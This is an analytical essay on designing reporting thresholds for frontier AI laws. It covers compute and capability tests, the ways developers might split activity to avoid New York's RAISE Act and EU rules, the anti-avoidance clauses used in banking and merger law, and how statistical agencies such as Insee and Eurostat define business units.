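A capability threshold can be fixed by the lawmaker or rise with the scores of the best models. Suppose an ability that could cause serious harm appears at a score of 60 on some scale. The lawmaker could set a fixed threshold at 60 or a moving threshold at 90% of the best model's score.

| Year | Best score | Moving line | Score of a new model | Fixed line covers it? | Moving line covers it? |
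|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 48 | no | yes |
| 2 | 70 | 63 | 65 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 90 | 81 | 70 | yes | no |

The moving threshold covers a harmless model in the first year. In the third year, it misses a dangerous model that is more capable than the one it covered in the second year.

The third-year model sometimes adds little danger because better ones already exist, which is an argument for moving levels. This depends on whether the same people can use the better models and whether defenders have had time to prepare. If the leading developers restrict dangerous uses and a smaller company publishes the weights of a model that scores 70, the smaller company gives attackers a new capability.

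The stronger argument for a moving level is administrative. A fixed line covers more models every year, and a regulator with the same staff has to divide its attention among them. The EU already faces this problem with its fixed compute threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumes that only about 5 to 15 providers will have systemic-risk duties, but estimates suggest that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. A moving level avoids this growth, but it also releases models from scrutiny without anybody deciding that they are safe.

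Fixed levels also need updating as models approach the maximum score on a test. Once a model scores 99.9%, the test can show that it passed a level, but not how far above that level it is or whether the next model is more dangerous. This also affects moving levels, because several models with nearly perfect scores will look equally advanced.

Whether a threshold is fixed or moving should probably depend on the duty it triggers. Safeguards against a particular harm, such as help with a biological weapon, should apply at a fixed level, which officials can raise deliberately if society's defences improve. A duty to keep the government informed about the state of the art suits a moving level, because the government learns little about the state of the art from old models.

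### A compute screen followed by a test

A numerical example can illustrate Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a first filter. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, of which 12 are dangerous. Twenty models exceed a compute threshold, including 9 of the dangerous ones. A capability test identifies 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Models tested | Dangerous models found | Harmless models flagged |
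|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Test alone | 200 | about 11 | about 19 |
| Compute, then test | 20 | about 8 | about 1 |

Testing every model finds the largest number of dangerous models, but it also flags the largest number of harmless ones and costs ten times as much as testing only the models above the screen. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on one run of Astra. At that price, one run for each of 200 models would cost $5.2 million, and a serious safety evaluation involves much more than one benchmark run. The US government's testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

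The combined rule finds fewer dangerous models than either of the others because it misses any model that either the compute threshold or the test misses. The compute threshold misses the three small ones, and the test misses about one of the nine large ones. The second error is more worrying for a lawmaker because it would exempt a model that the compute threshold had already caught. The EU's arrangement reduces that risk by keeping the duties in place until the provider has made its case for an exemption.

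A regulator can catch some of the small dangerous models that a compute threshold misses by testing smaller models when it has reason to. If researchers' warnings lead it to test ten more models, and two of them are among the three dangerous ones the threshold missed, the combined rule finds about 10 dangerous models with 30 tests and flags about 2 harmless ones. EU law allows this, because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

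## Splitting activity to stay below a threshold, and rules that add it back

A developer can stay below a compute threshold by splitting its work into parts that each fall below it, so a reporting rule has to specify which parts to add back together. If the rule combines too few, a developer can avoid it by changing how the work is divided on paper. Combining too many counts the same work several times and covers companies that pose no relevant risk.

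### What a developer can divide

| What the developer divides | Example | Clause that adds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Two sister companies earn $300 million each | common control, or persons acting in concert |
| Training runs | A run stops at 9×10^25 operations and resumes under another name | one total for all the computation behind the final weights |
| Models | A developer keeps a large model private and releases a small one distilled from it | a lower, secondary threshold for derived models |
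| Periods | A company spends $60 million in December and $60 million in January | a look-back period |
| Places | A company trains a model in one state and sells it in another | coverage of activity "in whole or in part" in the state |

The two clauses for companies require different evidence. Shareholdings and contracts usually provide evidence of control. The clause on acting in concert can cover companies with no common owner, but someone has to show that they were following a shared plan.

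A calendar-year limit of $100 million would miss the company in the table that splits its spending between two periods, but a rolling twelve-month window would count the full $120 million. Britain's rules for value-added tax (VAT), which exempt businesses with low turnover, apply the threshold to both past and expected turnover. A business must register if its turnover exceeded the threshold in the previous twelve months or is likely to exceed it in the next thirty days, as Liu, Lockwood and colleagues explain in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*.

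A drafter can also add a second trigger in another quantity, such as cost or users, because a split that reduces one quantity may not reduce the other. This works only if the rule joins the triggers with "or", so that a developer has to stay below both to avoid reporting. With "and", staying below either one is enough.

### New York's original text

The first version of New York's RAISE Act contained several of these clauses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it substantially, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

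The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had two definitions of a frontier model:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million
- a model distilled from one of those, if the distilled model's own compute cost was above $5 million

A large developer was a person that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training frontier models. All the act's duties fell on large developers.

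The $100 million total did very little to add up divided spending, because it counted only spending on frontier models. A developer that spent $180 million training two models at $90 million each would have had a total of zero under the act, because neither would have been a frontier model. A developer that trained one model for $101 million would have passed the total with that model alone. The total therefore mattered only to companies whose frontier models were all distilled ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary lists the $5 million test among the criteria for a large developer, but a company also had to pass the $100 million total. A company that distilled models for $6 million each would have needed 17 of them, at a total of $102 million.

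The distillation clause had more effect on companies that trained the teacher model themselves. Such a company was already a large developer, and the clause extended its duties to the smaller model it released. The original definition of "deploy" also included using a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so a company that used its private teacher model in its own business would have had duties for the teacher too.

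The clause had two gaps. It defined distillation as training a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a developer could argue that a noticeably weaker student did not qualify. It also applied only to students of a model that met the first definition. If a developer distilled a $120 million model into a $4 million one, and then used that to train an $8 million one, the last model's immediate teacher would not have been a frontier model. To cover the last model, a regulator would have had to argue that the original teacher's outputs had reached it through the $4 million model.

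The act's definition of compute cost used average published prices for cloud computing, so a developer could not lower its total by owning its chips or negotiating a discount. If computation worth $120 million at published prices cost a developer only $60 million on its own machines, the act would have counted $120 million. But the definition covered only "the final training run". If a developer stopped a run after spending $70 million and resumed it for another $50 million, it could claim that the final run cost $50 million. A court would probably have treated the two parts as one run, since developers use the phrase to exclude earlier experiments. The New York State Senate's first print of the bill, from March 2025, avoided this ambiguity by referring simply to computation used in training a model.

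The largest gap arose because the RAISE Act's first definition covered a model only if its training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. The blogger Zvi, in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, described this definition as mainly a test of whether a company had spent $100 million. A reader replied that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations for $99 million would not be covered, and that cheaper hardware would make this easier to achieve. On Heim and Koessler's figures, $100 million bought about 1.4×10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy about 2.9×10^26 in 2026. A developer could therefore have trained a model with 2.5×10^26 operations in 2026 and avoided the act without splitting up its activity.

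Two other clauses dealt with changes of ownership and company structure. Under the original act, a buyer became the large developer if the seller transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none. A seller that kept even a right to use the model would have remained responsible. The first print also would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable, but only if the companies had designed their structure "purposely and unreasonably" to limit or avoid liability and that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or other relief. This would have helped the state collect a fine from a developer with no assets, but it would not have combined two companies' spending to decide whether either was a large developer. The signed text omitted this clause.

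### Who each version covers

The 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It also dropped the separate definition for distilled models and the clause on transferred rights. The table applies both versions to hypothetical companies.

| Company | Annual revenue | Original text | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
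| Trains one model with 2×10^26 operations for $140 million | $50 million | large developer | frontier developer, but not large |
| Trains the same model two years later for $70 million | $5 billion | not covered | large frontier developer |
| Trains two models with 1.2×10^26 operations each, for $84 million each | $5 billion | not covered | large frontier developer |
| Distils one model for $6 million, with under 10^25 operations | $5 billion | not covered | not covered |
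| Distils 17 such models | $5 billion | large developer | not covered |
| Buys all rights to a frontier model but trains none | $5 billion | large developer | not covered |

The amendment is harder to avoid for a company that trains its own large models, because falling chip prices no longer take a model out of the definition and a group cannot reduce its revenue total by moving sales to an affiliate. It is easier to avoid for a company that relies on distillation or buys finished models. Zvi, citing an analysis by Epoch AI, thought xAI's Grok 3 was likely the only existing model above 10^26 operations, so the two versions would probably have covered nearly the same companies in 2025.

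The amendment also changes what a developer would want to split. Under the original text, the obvious way to avoid coverage was to keep each model's cost below $100 million. Under the amendment, a company with high revenue can avoid it only by keeping each model at or below 10^26 operations or having a company outside its control do the training.

### How companies respond to thresholds elsewhere

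Economists have studied thresholds in other fields by looking for bunching, where more companies are just below a threshold than there would be in a smooth distribution. In France, many labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. For example, the firm must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and send the authorities detailed monthly reports on its employment contracts.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records covering French firms from 1995 to 2007, including about 200,000 in manufacturing. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in these records there was a bulge just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Firms also stayed just below the threshold for longer. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 for two years running, compared with 4% at 47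 and 2% at 52.

Garicano and colleagues then built a model of how large each firm would have become without the laws. They estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and that a firm at the margin was choosing between 49 employees without the extra duties and about 59 with them. The cost estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the bulge is visible in the raw data. It is less clear in a second dataset, compiled from payroll returns, which counts employees differently. They doubt that false returns explain much of the pattern, because French employers who lie about how many people they employ risk heavy fines and prison.

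Liu and colleagues studied the British VAT threshold, which rose from £58,000 to £81,000 of annual turnover between 2004 and 2014. They linked VAT and corporation tax records for 968,353 companies. The excess of companies just below the threshold was about 1.4 times (standard error 0.2) the number they expected in an average £1,000 band of turnover nearby. They found suggestive evidence that some companies stayed below the threshold by under-reporting sales.

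But 43% of the companies below the threshold had registered anyway, because a registered business can reclaim the VAT it pays on its purchases. Bunching was strongest among companies that had little to gain from registering, such as those selling mainly to consumers. The study covers only stand-alone companies, so it doesn't show how often owners split a business into several companies.

These results suggest that some AI developers would stop just below a threshold if the burden of reporting outweighed the benefit of the extra computation. The incentive is probably strongest for a developer that planned to exceed the threshold only slightly. Reducing a run from 1.05×10^26 operations to 9.9×10^25 would change the model very little. A developer competing at the frontier would lose much more by staying below the threshold. If its rivals' runs grew fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated,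 after two years it would be using a sixteenth as much computation as they were.

Some developers may also resemble the companies that register for VAT voluntarily, in that they have less reason to stay below a threshold. According to the legislature's findings in the New York State Senate's text of the amendment, major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice. A developer that already publishes a framework gains less by avoiding a law that requires one.

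The commentary on New York's act by Zvi, Morrison Foerster, Davis Wright Tremaine and Mondaq contains no documented case of an AI developer splitting its activity to avoid a reporting threshold. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the duties are new, most leading developers keep their total training compute secret, and a successful split produces no report. The economists' method would not help much, since it needs thousands of companies and only a few train models near 10^26 operations. A single model at 9.8×10^25 could fall just below that level by chance, so a regulator would need internal plans or messages to show why the developer stopped.

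### What the authorities must prove about intent

Three existing rules each have one clause that adds amounts together automatically and another that deals with deliberate avoidance. They show how much it matters whether a motive has to be proved.

| Rule | What it adds automatically | What the authorities must show to prove avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting of cash transactions | one person's cash at a bank in one business day, if the bank knows of the connection | the person divided the cash to evade the report |
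| US merger notification | the shares a buyer already holds and those it is buying | the purpose of the arrangement was to avoid notification |
| EU Digital Markets Act | the turnover of all companies in a group | the company divided its services in order to circumvent the thresholds |

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day, and the bank knows this, it must report the $11,000 total, whatever the customer's motive. This rule doesn't require a report if the customer deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, because neither day's total exceeds $10,000. But a separate law makes it a crime to split transactions to evade the report, even across different days or banks. Prosecutors must prove that the customer knew about the reporting requirement and split the cash to evade it, but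 not that the money came from crime.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove that a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed money to a casino, had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each. Congress removed the knowledge requirement later that year.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino rules on large mergers count all the shares a buyer will hold after a purchase, so a buyer cannot avoid notification by acquiring a company in small steps. To cover other schemes, the rules require the authorities to disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" notification and to look at the substance instead. In the regulation's example, two companies want to form a joint venture. One creates a subsidiary with almost no assets and sells half of it to the other for $1,500, and both then invest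 the money intended for the venture. Each step alone would be exempt, but the authorities would treat the whole sequence as the formation of a joint venture.

Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a company to divide its services by contractual, commercial, technical or other means "in order to circumvent" the thresholds for becoming a gatekeeper, a large platform company with special duties under the Act. If the European Commission suspects this, it can demand information, and it can still designate the company as a gatekeeper despite the division. The Act has applied only since May 2023, so courts have had far less time to test this clause than the American clauses.

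An AI developer could usually offer a technical reason for a split. Suppose it trains two models with 9×10^25 operations each, one for programming and one for general conversation, and sends each user's question to whichever suits it better. It might have chosen two specialised models because they are cheaper to run than a single larger one, because it wanted to stay below 10^26 operations, or both. A purpose clause should therefore specify whether avoiding the threshold has to be the only purpose, the main one or one of several.

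It is therefore better to add foreseeable splits back together automatically, and to keep the purpose clause for schemes the drafter did not foresee. As in the merger rules, that clause can first apply the ordinary test as if the split had not happened, before any punishment. This seems proportionate when the underlying duty is only to report.

New York's definitions contain no general anti-avoidance clause. Morrison Foerster notes that the new state office has broad authority to make rules implementing the act. The office could use that authority to require more information about connected companies and runs, but a rule that extended the act to developers outside the statutory definitions would be open to legal challenge.

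### Counting the same work too often

Rules that add activity back together can also overcount. Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with 8.0×10^25 operations and then makes five derivatives of it, for law, medicine, programming, translation and teaching. Each derivative takes another 0.3×10^25 operations, for a total of 8.3×10^25 including the base model. The figures below are in units of 10^25 operations, and the threshold is 10.

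| Method | Calculation | Total | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single model | 8.0 + 0.3 | 8.3 | no |
| All the laboratory's training, counted once | 8.0 + 5 × 0.3 | 9.5 | no |
| Sum of the six models' totals | 8.0 + 5 × 8.3 | 49.5 | yes |

The last method counts the base model six times. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, the laboratory spent $66.5 million on training, but the six totals add up to $346.5 million. A rule with a $100 million threshold for a developer's total spending would wrongly cover this laboratory if it added up each model's full cost.

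New York's original wording would probably have avoided this. It counted only the final training run, so the cost of each derivative was arguably just the $2.1 million for its own fine-tuning, and the base model's cost would not have been counted six times. But the same wording might have let a developer divide one run into two. The first print's broader wording guarded better against such splitting but risked counting the base model's cost repeatedly.

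Double counting is worse when other companies make the derivatives. Suppose the base model took 2×10^26 operations, and five companies, including a hospital group and a bank, each spend $2.1 million adapting it, which adds 3×10^24 operations. If a rule attributes all the computation behind a model to whoever last trained it, each company's total is 2.03×10^26 operations, and each must report as if it had trained a frontier model. The regulator then receives six reports about largely the same training run. New York's current act avoids this by counting only each developer's own computation. One of the five adaptations might still be dangerous, but the regulator couldn't tell which one from the base model's computation.

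A similar concern influenced the debate about distilled models. The first print counted a distilled model as a frontier model however little it cost. But it applied only to developers that had trained a frontier model costing more than $5 million, and its $100 million total included only frontier models. A reader of Zvi's article thought the $5 million minimum added later was needed to exclude a hypothetical hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models and whose intern then spent a few hundred dollars distilling a frontier model. The first print would probably have excluded that fund too.

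The $5 million minimum mattered for a company with many cheap distilled models. A company that spent $6 million on one such model and $1 million on each of 95 others would have spent $101 million in total, making it a large developer under the first print. Under the signed text, only the $6 million model counted. The minimum excluded trivial models, but it also let a company split a large distillation programme into pieces of less than $5 million.

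Clauses on acting in concert can also combine computation that should be counted separately. Suppose three universities share methods and training data, but each trains its own model with 4×10^25 operations. A clause that combined their computation because they cooperate would produce a total of 1.2×10^26 operations and cover an ordinary academic collaboration.

A drafter can prevent both splitting and double counting by requiring a list that records each training run once, with its number of operations and the earlier runs whose weights it used. A model's total is the sum of the operations in the runs that led to its weights, and a developer's total is the sum across all its runs, each counted once. In the first example, each derivative's total is 8.3 and the laboratory's is 9.5. If the laboratory stopped the base run halfway and resumed it under another name, the list would have one more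 entry, but every total would stay the same.

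## How statistical agencies define and maintain units

Statistical agencies had to deal with activity divided among several companies long before AI laws did. In the late 1990s, France's two large carmakers each turned their production sites into separate companies. These companies rented staff and machines from other companies in the group and sold their output to yet others. Haag reports in *Le profilage à l'Insee* that this nearly tripled the French car industry's turnover on paper, although the factories could make no more cars than before. Insee, France's national statistics institute, now treats such a set of companies as one business.

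To do this, an agency has to keep four kinds of unit apart:

- the legal unit, which is a company, another legal person or a self-employed individual
- the statistical unit, which the figures describe and which may combine several legal units
- the reporting unit, which fills in the return
- the unit of analysis, which suits a particular research question and may not match any company's accounts

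Insee collects data from each legal unit and uses the data to calculate figures for the whole business, so a business made up of five companies can have five reporting units and one statistical unit. The unit of analysis can differ from both. Economists who study how industries supply one another, for example, want units that each make a single kind of product. Few businesses make only one kind, so agencies reconstruct such units from other data.

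AI laws mostly use one word, "developer" or "provider", for the first three. This causes problems when a contractor has the training records but its client has the legal duty, as can happen in the EU when a bank orders a model and releases it under its own name.

### Control, autonomy, activity and place

Europe's main definitions come from the Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 696/93* (1993), which is still in force. Regulation (EU) 2019/2152, which governs business statistics and the registers they draw on, relies on these definitions. The table shows four of the eight European units and the two main units of the US Census Bureau.

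| Unit | Criterion | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise group | control | all the enterprises under one head, which no other legal unit controls |
| Enterprise | autonomy of decision | the smallest combination of legal units that produces goods or services and has some freedom in using its current resources |
| Kind-of-activity unit | activity | all the parts of an enterprise that do one type of work |
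| Local unit | place | an enterprise, or part of one, at a single site |
| Firm (US) | ownership or control | one or more establishments in the United States under common ownership or control |
| Establishment (US) | place | a single physical location where business takes place |

A firm in American statistics is closer to the domestic part of an enterprise group than to a European enterprise, because its definition does not require autonomy.

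Statistical groups do not overlap, but the groups in company accounts can, so adding up accounting groups can count the same company twice. The regulation avoids this by starting from the top parent company, adding the companies under its majority control and ignoring links that last less than a year. If two companies own a laboratory equally and neither controls it, the laboratory therefore belongs to neither group. The American merger rules, however, treat both owners as controlling it.

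Even so, the regulation describes the group as too varied and unstable to be the main unit. It uses the enterprise instead, which must be able to make some of its own decisions. A company that exists only for tax reasons and works only for a sister company does not qualify, so statisticians attach it to the company it serves.

For part of an enterprise to count as a kind-of-activity unit, the enterprise's information system must be able to provide at least that part's output, purchases, staff costs, operating surplus, employment and investment. A local unit depends strictly on place. Two sites in the same town are two local units, but a public road running through a site does not divide it.

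Support work such as bookkeeping or transport does not count as a separate activity, because nearly every business needs it. The regulation calls this work ancillary and expressly excludes research and development from the category. If an AI group puts its researchers in a subsidiary that serves only sister companies, statisticians should still record the research as a distinct activity when they have separate data for it, though the subsidiary may lack the autonomy to be an enterprise.

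Agencies choose a unit to suit each set of statistics. They use the enterprise for annual figures on the structure of the economy, while Eurostat (2021), the EU's statistical office, gives the kind-of-activity unit as the standard for monthly and quarterly figures. An AI law could similarly apply a compute threshold to the model and a revenue threshold to the corporate group, as the American state laws do.

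### Keeping a business register

Each agency lists its units in a statistical business register, a database in which every unit has an identity number. Eurostat's *European business statistics methodological manual for statistical business registers* (2021) describes how staff update it from tax records, company registers and other sources:

1. They store each incoming file unaltered, outside the register. Tax offices change their databases constantly and cannot reproduce an old version later.
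2. They check that the file has the expected number of records and that the values are plausible.
3. They convert its units and definitions. A file on value-added tax, for example, may omit sales that are exempt from the tax.
4. They match each record to a unit in the register. This is easy if both use the same identity number. Otherwise they compare names, addresses and activities, and look into doubtful matches by hand.
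5. If two sources disagree, they use the one they have ranked as more reliable for that item, and note the source and date beside the figure.

The manual also recommends keeping the records of closed units, marking them as historical, and linking the units that existed before a merger to those that existed after it. This lets an analyst trace a business through several reorganisations. A list of training runs would need similar records and links, since the computation used to train a retired model still counts towards the models that developers built from its weights.

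Agencies may give an existing business a new identity number because they have corrected an error or changed their method, so anyone counting new businesses has to leave those cases out.

### Working out what a large group contains

Administrative records show which companies exist and often who owns them, but not who makes the decisions. For the largest groups, agencies find this out by profiling. Haag describes how Insee's profilers meet a group's managers and ask which companies form each enterprise. They then collect accounts and survey answers for the enterprises and check these against the individual companies' data.

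Autonomy is the hardest thing to judge. Insee asks whether part of a group has its own managing director and the staff and premises it needs, makes economic sense as a whole, and sells mainly to the market rather than to the rest of the group. The group must also be able to supply data for that part. The part doesn't have to own its intellectual property or decide on heavy investment, since parent companies almost always keep those powers.

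By these criteria, an AI laboratory with 500 researchers and its own director and building would not be an enterprise if it supplied models only to its parent. Statisticians would combine it with the companies that sell its work. A laboratory that sold most of its output to outside customers could be an enterprise even if its parent owned every patent and approved every large training run.

In 2019, Insee profiled about 50 groups by hand and planned to reach 70. Haag calls that limit arbitrary, because the 71st group has almost the same economic weight as the 70th. A computer program handles the more than 100,000 other groups. It cannot assess autonomy, so it treats all of a group's companies as one enterprise, except companies outside the scope of the annual statistics, such as banks and farms.

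Manual profiling also needs the cooperation of the groups being profiled. Insee's *Statistiques annuelles d'entreprises*, a 2019 note for journalists, describes the arrangement as a "gentleman agreement". Profiling takes up a lot of the groups' time, and some have to build a special information system to produce the figures Insee wants.

### One picture of a multinational

National registers cover only domestic units, so each records only part of a multinational. Eurostat's *Multinational enterprise groups in EuroGroups Register (EGR)* describes a shared register, updated yearly, for EU and European Free Trade Association countries.

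National institutes supply records of the companies in their own countries and what they know about who controls them. The shared register gives each company a cross-border identifier and combines the national records. For instance, the Spanish institute may know that a company in Dublin owns one in Madrid, while the Irish institute knows that a Dutch company owns the one in Dublin. Together, the two records show that all three companies belong to one group with a Dutch head.

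The institutes then have to agree on where the group takes its strategic decisions. Eurostat's register manual calls this place the global decision centre and distinguishes it from the global group head, the company at the top of the chain of control. The two can differ if, for example, the top company is a holding company with no staff. The institute in the decision centre's country leads the checking of the group as a whole, and the others check their own parts. This works less well for a group run from California, because the United States does not take part. Europe's institutes depend more on commercial databases and on what the group's European subsidiaries can tell them.

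### How the new unit changed French statistics

The EU defined the enterprise in 1993, but many countries continued to publish figures for legal units. According to Insee (2019), Eurostat asked them in 2015 to apply the definition. France had already treated some large groups as enterprises, and it first applied the definition fully in its data for 2017. Haag compares the results for units with more than 250 employees.

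| Share of the French total | Legal units | Enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 38% | 52% |
| Value added | 41% | 57% |
| Exports | 61% | 86% |

The new statistical unit changed the figures even though no company had hired anyone or exported more. Three companies with 100 employees each in the same group count as three small or medium-sized businesses under the old unit and one mid-sized business with 300 employees under the new one. Trading and service companies in mainly industrial groups now also count as industry, which raised industry's share of value added by 2 or 3 percentage points.

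The change of definition had the most effect on figures for the largest businesses. SFdS (2014), from the French statistical society, gives earlier figures for the same change. The total number of enterprises fell only slightly, from 2.8 million to 2.7 million, but the number with more than 5,000 employees doubled from 100 to 200, and their share of GDP rose from 7% to 17%. A reporting threshold for frontier AI concerns the few largest companies, where the choice of unit has the most effect.

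Total turnover fell by about 7%, because sales inside an enterprise no longer count. Insee's note for journalists explains this with a carmaker divided into five companies. The table gives their purchases and sales in thousands of euros.

| Company | Buys | Sells | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys parts for the group | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| First component maker | 70 | 110 | 40 |
| Second component maker | 40 | 80 | 40 |
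| Assembles cars | 190 | 210 | 20 |
| Sells cars to customers | 210 | 300 | 90 |
| Sum | 610 | 810 | 200 |

Only the last company sells to outsiders, so the enterprise's turnover is 300, not 810. Its value added is 200 either way, because one company's internal sale is another's purchase and the two cancel. For the same reason, the change of unit did not affect France's GDP.

Insee calls value added and employment additive because an enterprise's figure is the sum of its companies' figures. Turnover, purchases and debts are non-additive because adding up the companies' figures would include dealings between them.

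The distinction also helps with computation. A group can add up the operations that its laboratories each perform themselves, but adding up cumulative training compute can count the same operations more than once. In the previous section, adding up the six models' totals counted their base model's compute six times.

The new unit also made the 2017 figures incomparable with earlier ones. Insee therefore recalculated the 2016 figures with the new method, so that users could separate real growth from the effect of the new definition. When the EU revised its classification of economic activities, the European Commission similarly required some data for 2021 to 2023 under the new codes.

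An AI regulator would need to do the same if it changed what counts towards a total. In the earlier ledger for one hypothetical laboratory, the total was 10.4 units with private synthetic data, and 16.9 when the teacher and failed runs were also included. If the rule switched from the first total to the second between two reports, the laboratory's computation would appear to have risen by more than 60%.

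### When a changed business is still the same business

An agency also has to decide when one business ends and another begins. Eurostat's register manual gives rules for this that overlap heavily with those in the joint Eurostat–OECD manual on business demography, the statistics of business births and deaths. In principle, an enterprise survives if its staff, equipment, premises, management and goodwill largely continue. Checking all this for millions of small businesses would cost too much, so the manual uses three things that registers already record.

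| What changes | Is it the same enterprise? |
|---|---|
| The controlling legal unit | yes |
| The main activity | yes |
| The main location | yes |
| The controlling legal unit and the main activity | no |
| The controlling legal unit and the main location | no, except for a small business that becomes a company when it moves |

If a baker retires and sells the shop to someone who keeps baking, the agency treats it as the same enterprise, because the ovens, premises and customers probably stay the same. If the buyer turns it into a phone shop, the agency closes the old record and opens a new one. An enterprise also continues if the same owner abruptly changes its activity at the same address.

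When several enterprises are involved, the agency must decide which, if any, continues. The table shows what happens to their identity numbers in the simplest cases.

| Event | Enterprises before | Enterprises after | Numbers deleted | Numbers created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Takeover | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Break-up | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Split-off | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

None of these events counts as a birth or a death, since the staff and equipment existed both before and after. But the agency's classification can differ from the public description. When the supermarket groups Ahold and Delhaize combined in 2016, business news called it a merger. Under Eurostat's basic rule for groups, it was a takeover and Ahold's group continued, because the Dutch company that made Ahold's strategic decisions kept its legal identity and changed only its name.

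The OECD manual warns that a takeover can make a business appear to be growing fast. AI figures would have the same problem. If a developer that performs 3×10^25 training operations a year buys one that performs 2×10^25, its reported total rises by two-thirds, even though the two together do no more training than before. Keeping the acquired developer's old record and linking it to the buyer's would show that the acquisition caused the rise.

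A similar rule could decide when a modified AI model is new, based on the company that controls it, the pre-training run behind its weights and its main purpose. A company that took over a model and sold it unchanged would still have the same model. If the company also retrained it for a different purpose, it would have a new model, and could determine this without knowing the original's training compute. The weakness is that a model taken over and cheaply adapted for hospitals would also count as new, although the adaptation may have changed it very little. Statistical agencies can accept some odd results like this because they don't impose safety duties on whoever owns the new record.

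### Applying the units to OpenAI

OpenAI is a useful test because its owners' control is not proportional to their shares. Its reorganisation in October 2025 gave the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26% of the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Two other companies deal with customers: OpenAI OpCo, LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited, which supplies ChatGPT in most of Europe. OpenAI has other subsidiaries, but these four legal units are enough to show how the method works.

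| Unit | Likely answer for OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Enterprise group | the Foundation and everything it controls |
| Enterprise | OpenAI Group PBC with its operating companies |
| Kind-of-activity units | research and development; supply of AI services |
| Local units | each office or other site where OpenAI's own staff work |

Which entity heads the group depends on the test of control. Under the 1993 regulation, statisticians are to consider the power to appoint directors, which makes the Foundation the head. Insee's automatic method includes only companies in which the head holds more than 50%, so it would exclude the Foundation and make OpenAI Group PBC the head.

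Training and deployment probably belong to the same enterprise, because the researchers mainly supply OpenAI's own products and so would fail Insee's market test. But they are different activities, so training would fall under the research unit and deployment under the services unit. The research unit's reporting unit would probably be OpenAI OpCo, although a profiler would first check which company employs the researchers and pays for the computing. For the services unit, OpenAI Ireland would report for most of Europe and OpenAI OpCo for the United States.

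National statistics would record each country's part of this arrangement separately. Ireland's would show a company with large sales and little or no training. In US statistics, a firm includes only domestic establishments, so the Census Bureau's figures would include the training but not the Irish company. Haag concedes that limiting an enterprise to one country can remove some of the autonomy that is supposed to define it. A national enterprise would be a poor unit for an AI law because the sales and the training could fall in different countries.

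Recording local units would also miss most of the computing. With a few exceptions, a site counts as a business's local unit only if someone works there for that business. OpenAI rents much of its computing from other companies, whose staff run the data centres. Those data centres are the other companies' local units, so a list of OpenAI's own sites would not show where it trains its models.

### Where the comparison fails

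Statistical agencies mainly want accurate totals, so they can accept errors about individual businesses. For example, when two classifications do not match exactly, an agency may assign new codes in its register by probability. Eurostat's manual says that this should give accurate results in aggregate but not necessarily for each unit.

Insee's automatic method for turnover shows how large such an error can be. If one company in a group could plausibly supply another, the program subtracts the most that the first could have sold to the second. Suppose the supplier's sales are €150 million, while the other company buys €100 million of materials and sells €400 million of products. Their sales total €550 million, and the program subtracts €100 million, leaving €450 million. If the supplier really sold only €30 million to the other company, the correct figure is €520 million. With a legal threshold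 of €500 million, the program would have wrongly exempted the group.

In a national total, such errors can partly cancel, because the program removes nothing when there is no reason to assume a link, and so overstates the turnover of other groups. An agency's totals may still be good even if it misclassifies 1,000 of 100,000 groups. A regulator can't rely on errors cancelling, because if it misclassifies one of ten frontier developers, that developer escapes its duties or has to meet duties not meant for it.

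Statistical agencies deliberately accept errors about single businesses in their surveys. In *Le traitement des changements de contours des entreprises par partage des poids*, Fizzala discusses how Insee shares out sampling weights when the boundaries of an enterprise change. In a survey of one business in ten, each selected business has a weight of 10, because it represents itself and nine others. If a selected business has merged with one that Insee did not select, the combined business can get half that weight, 5. That figure does not describe any actual business, but the estimates are right on average over many samples. A legal duty to report cannot be shared out in this way, because a developer either reports or does not.

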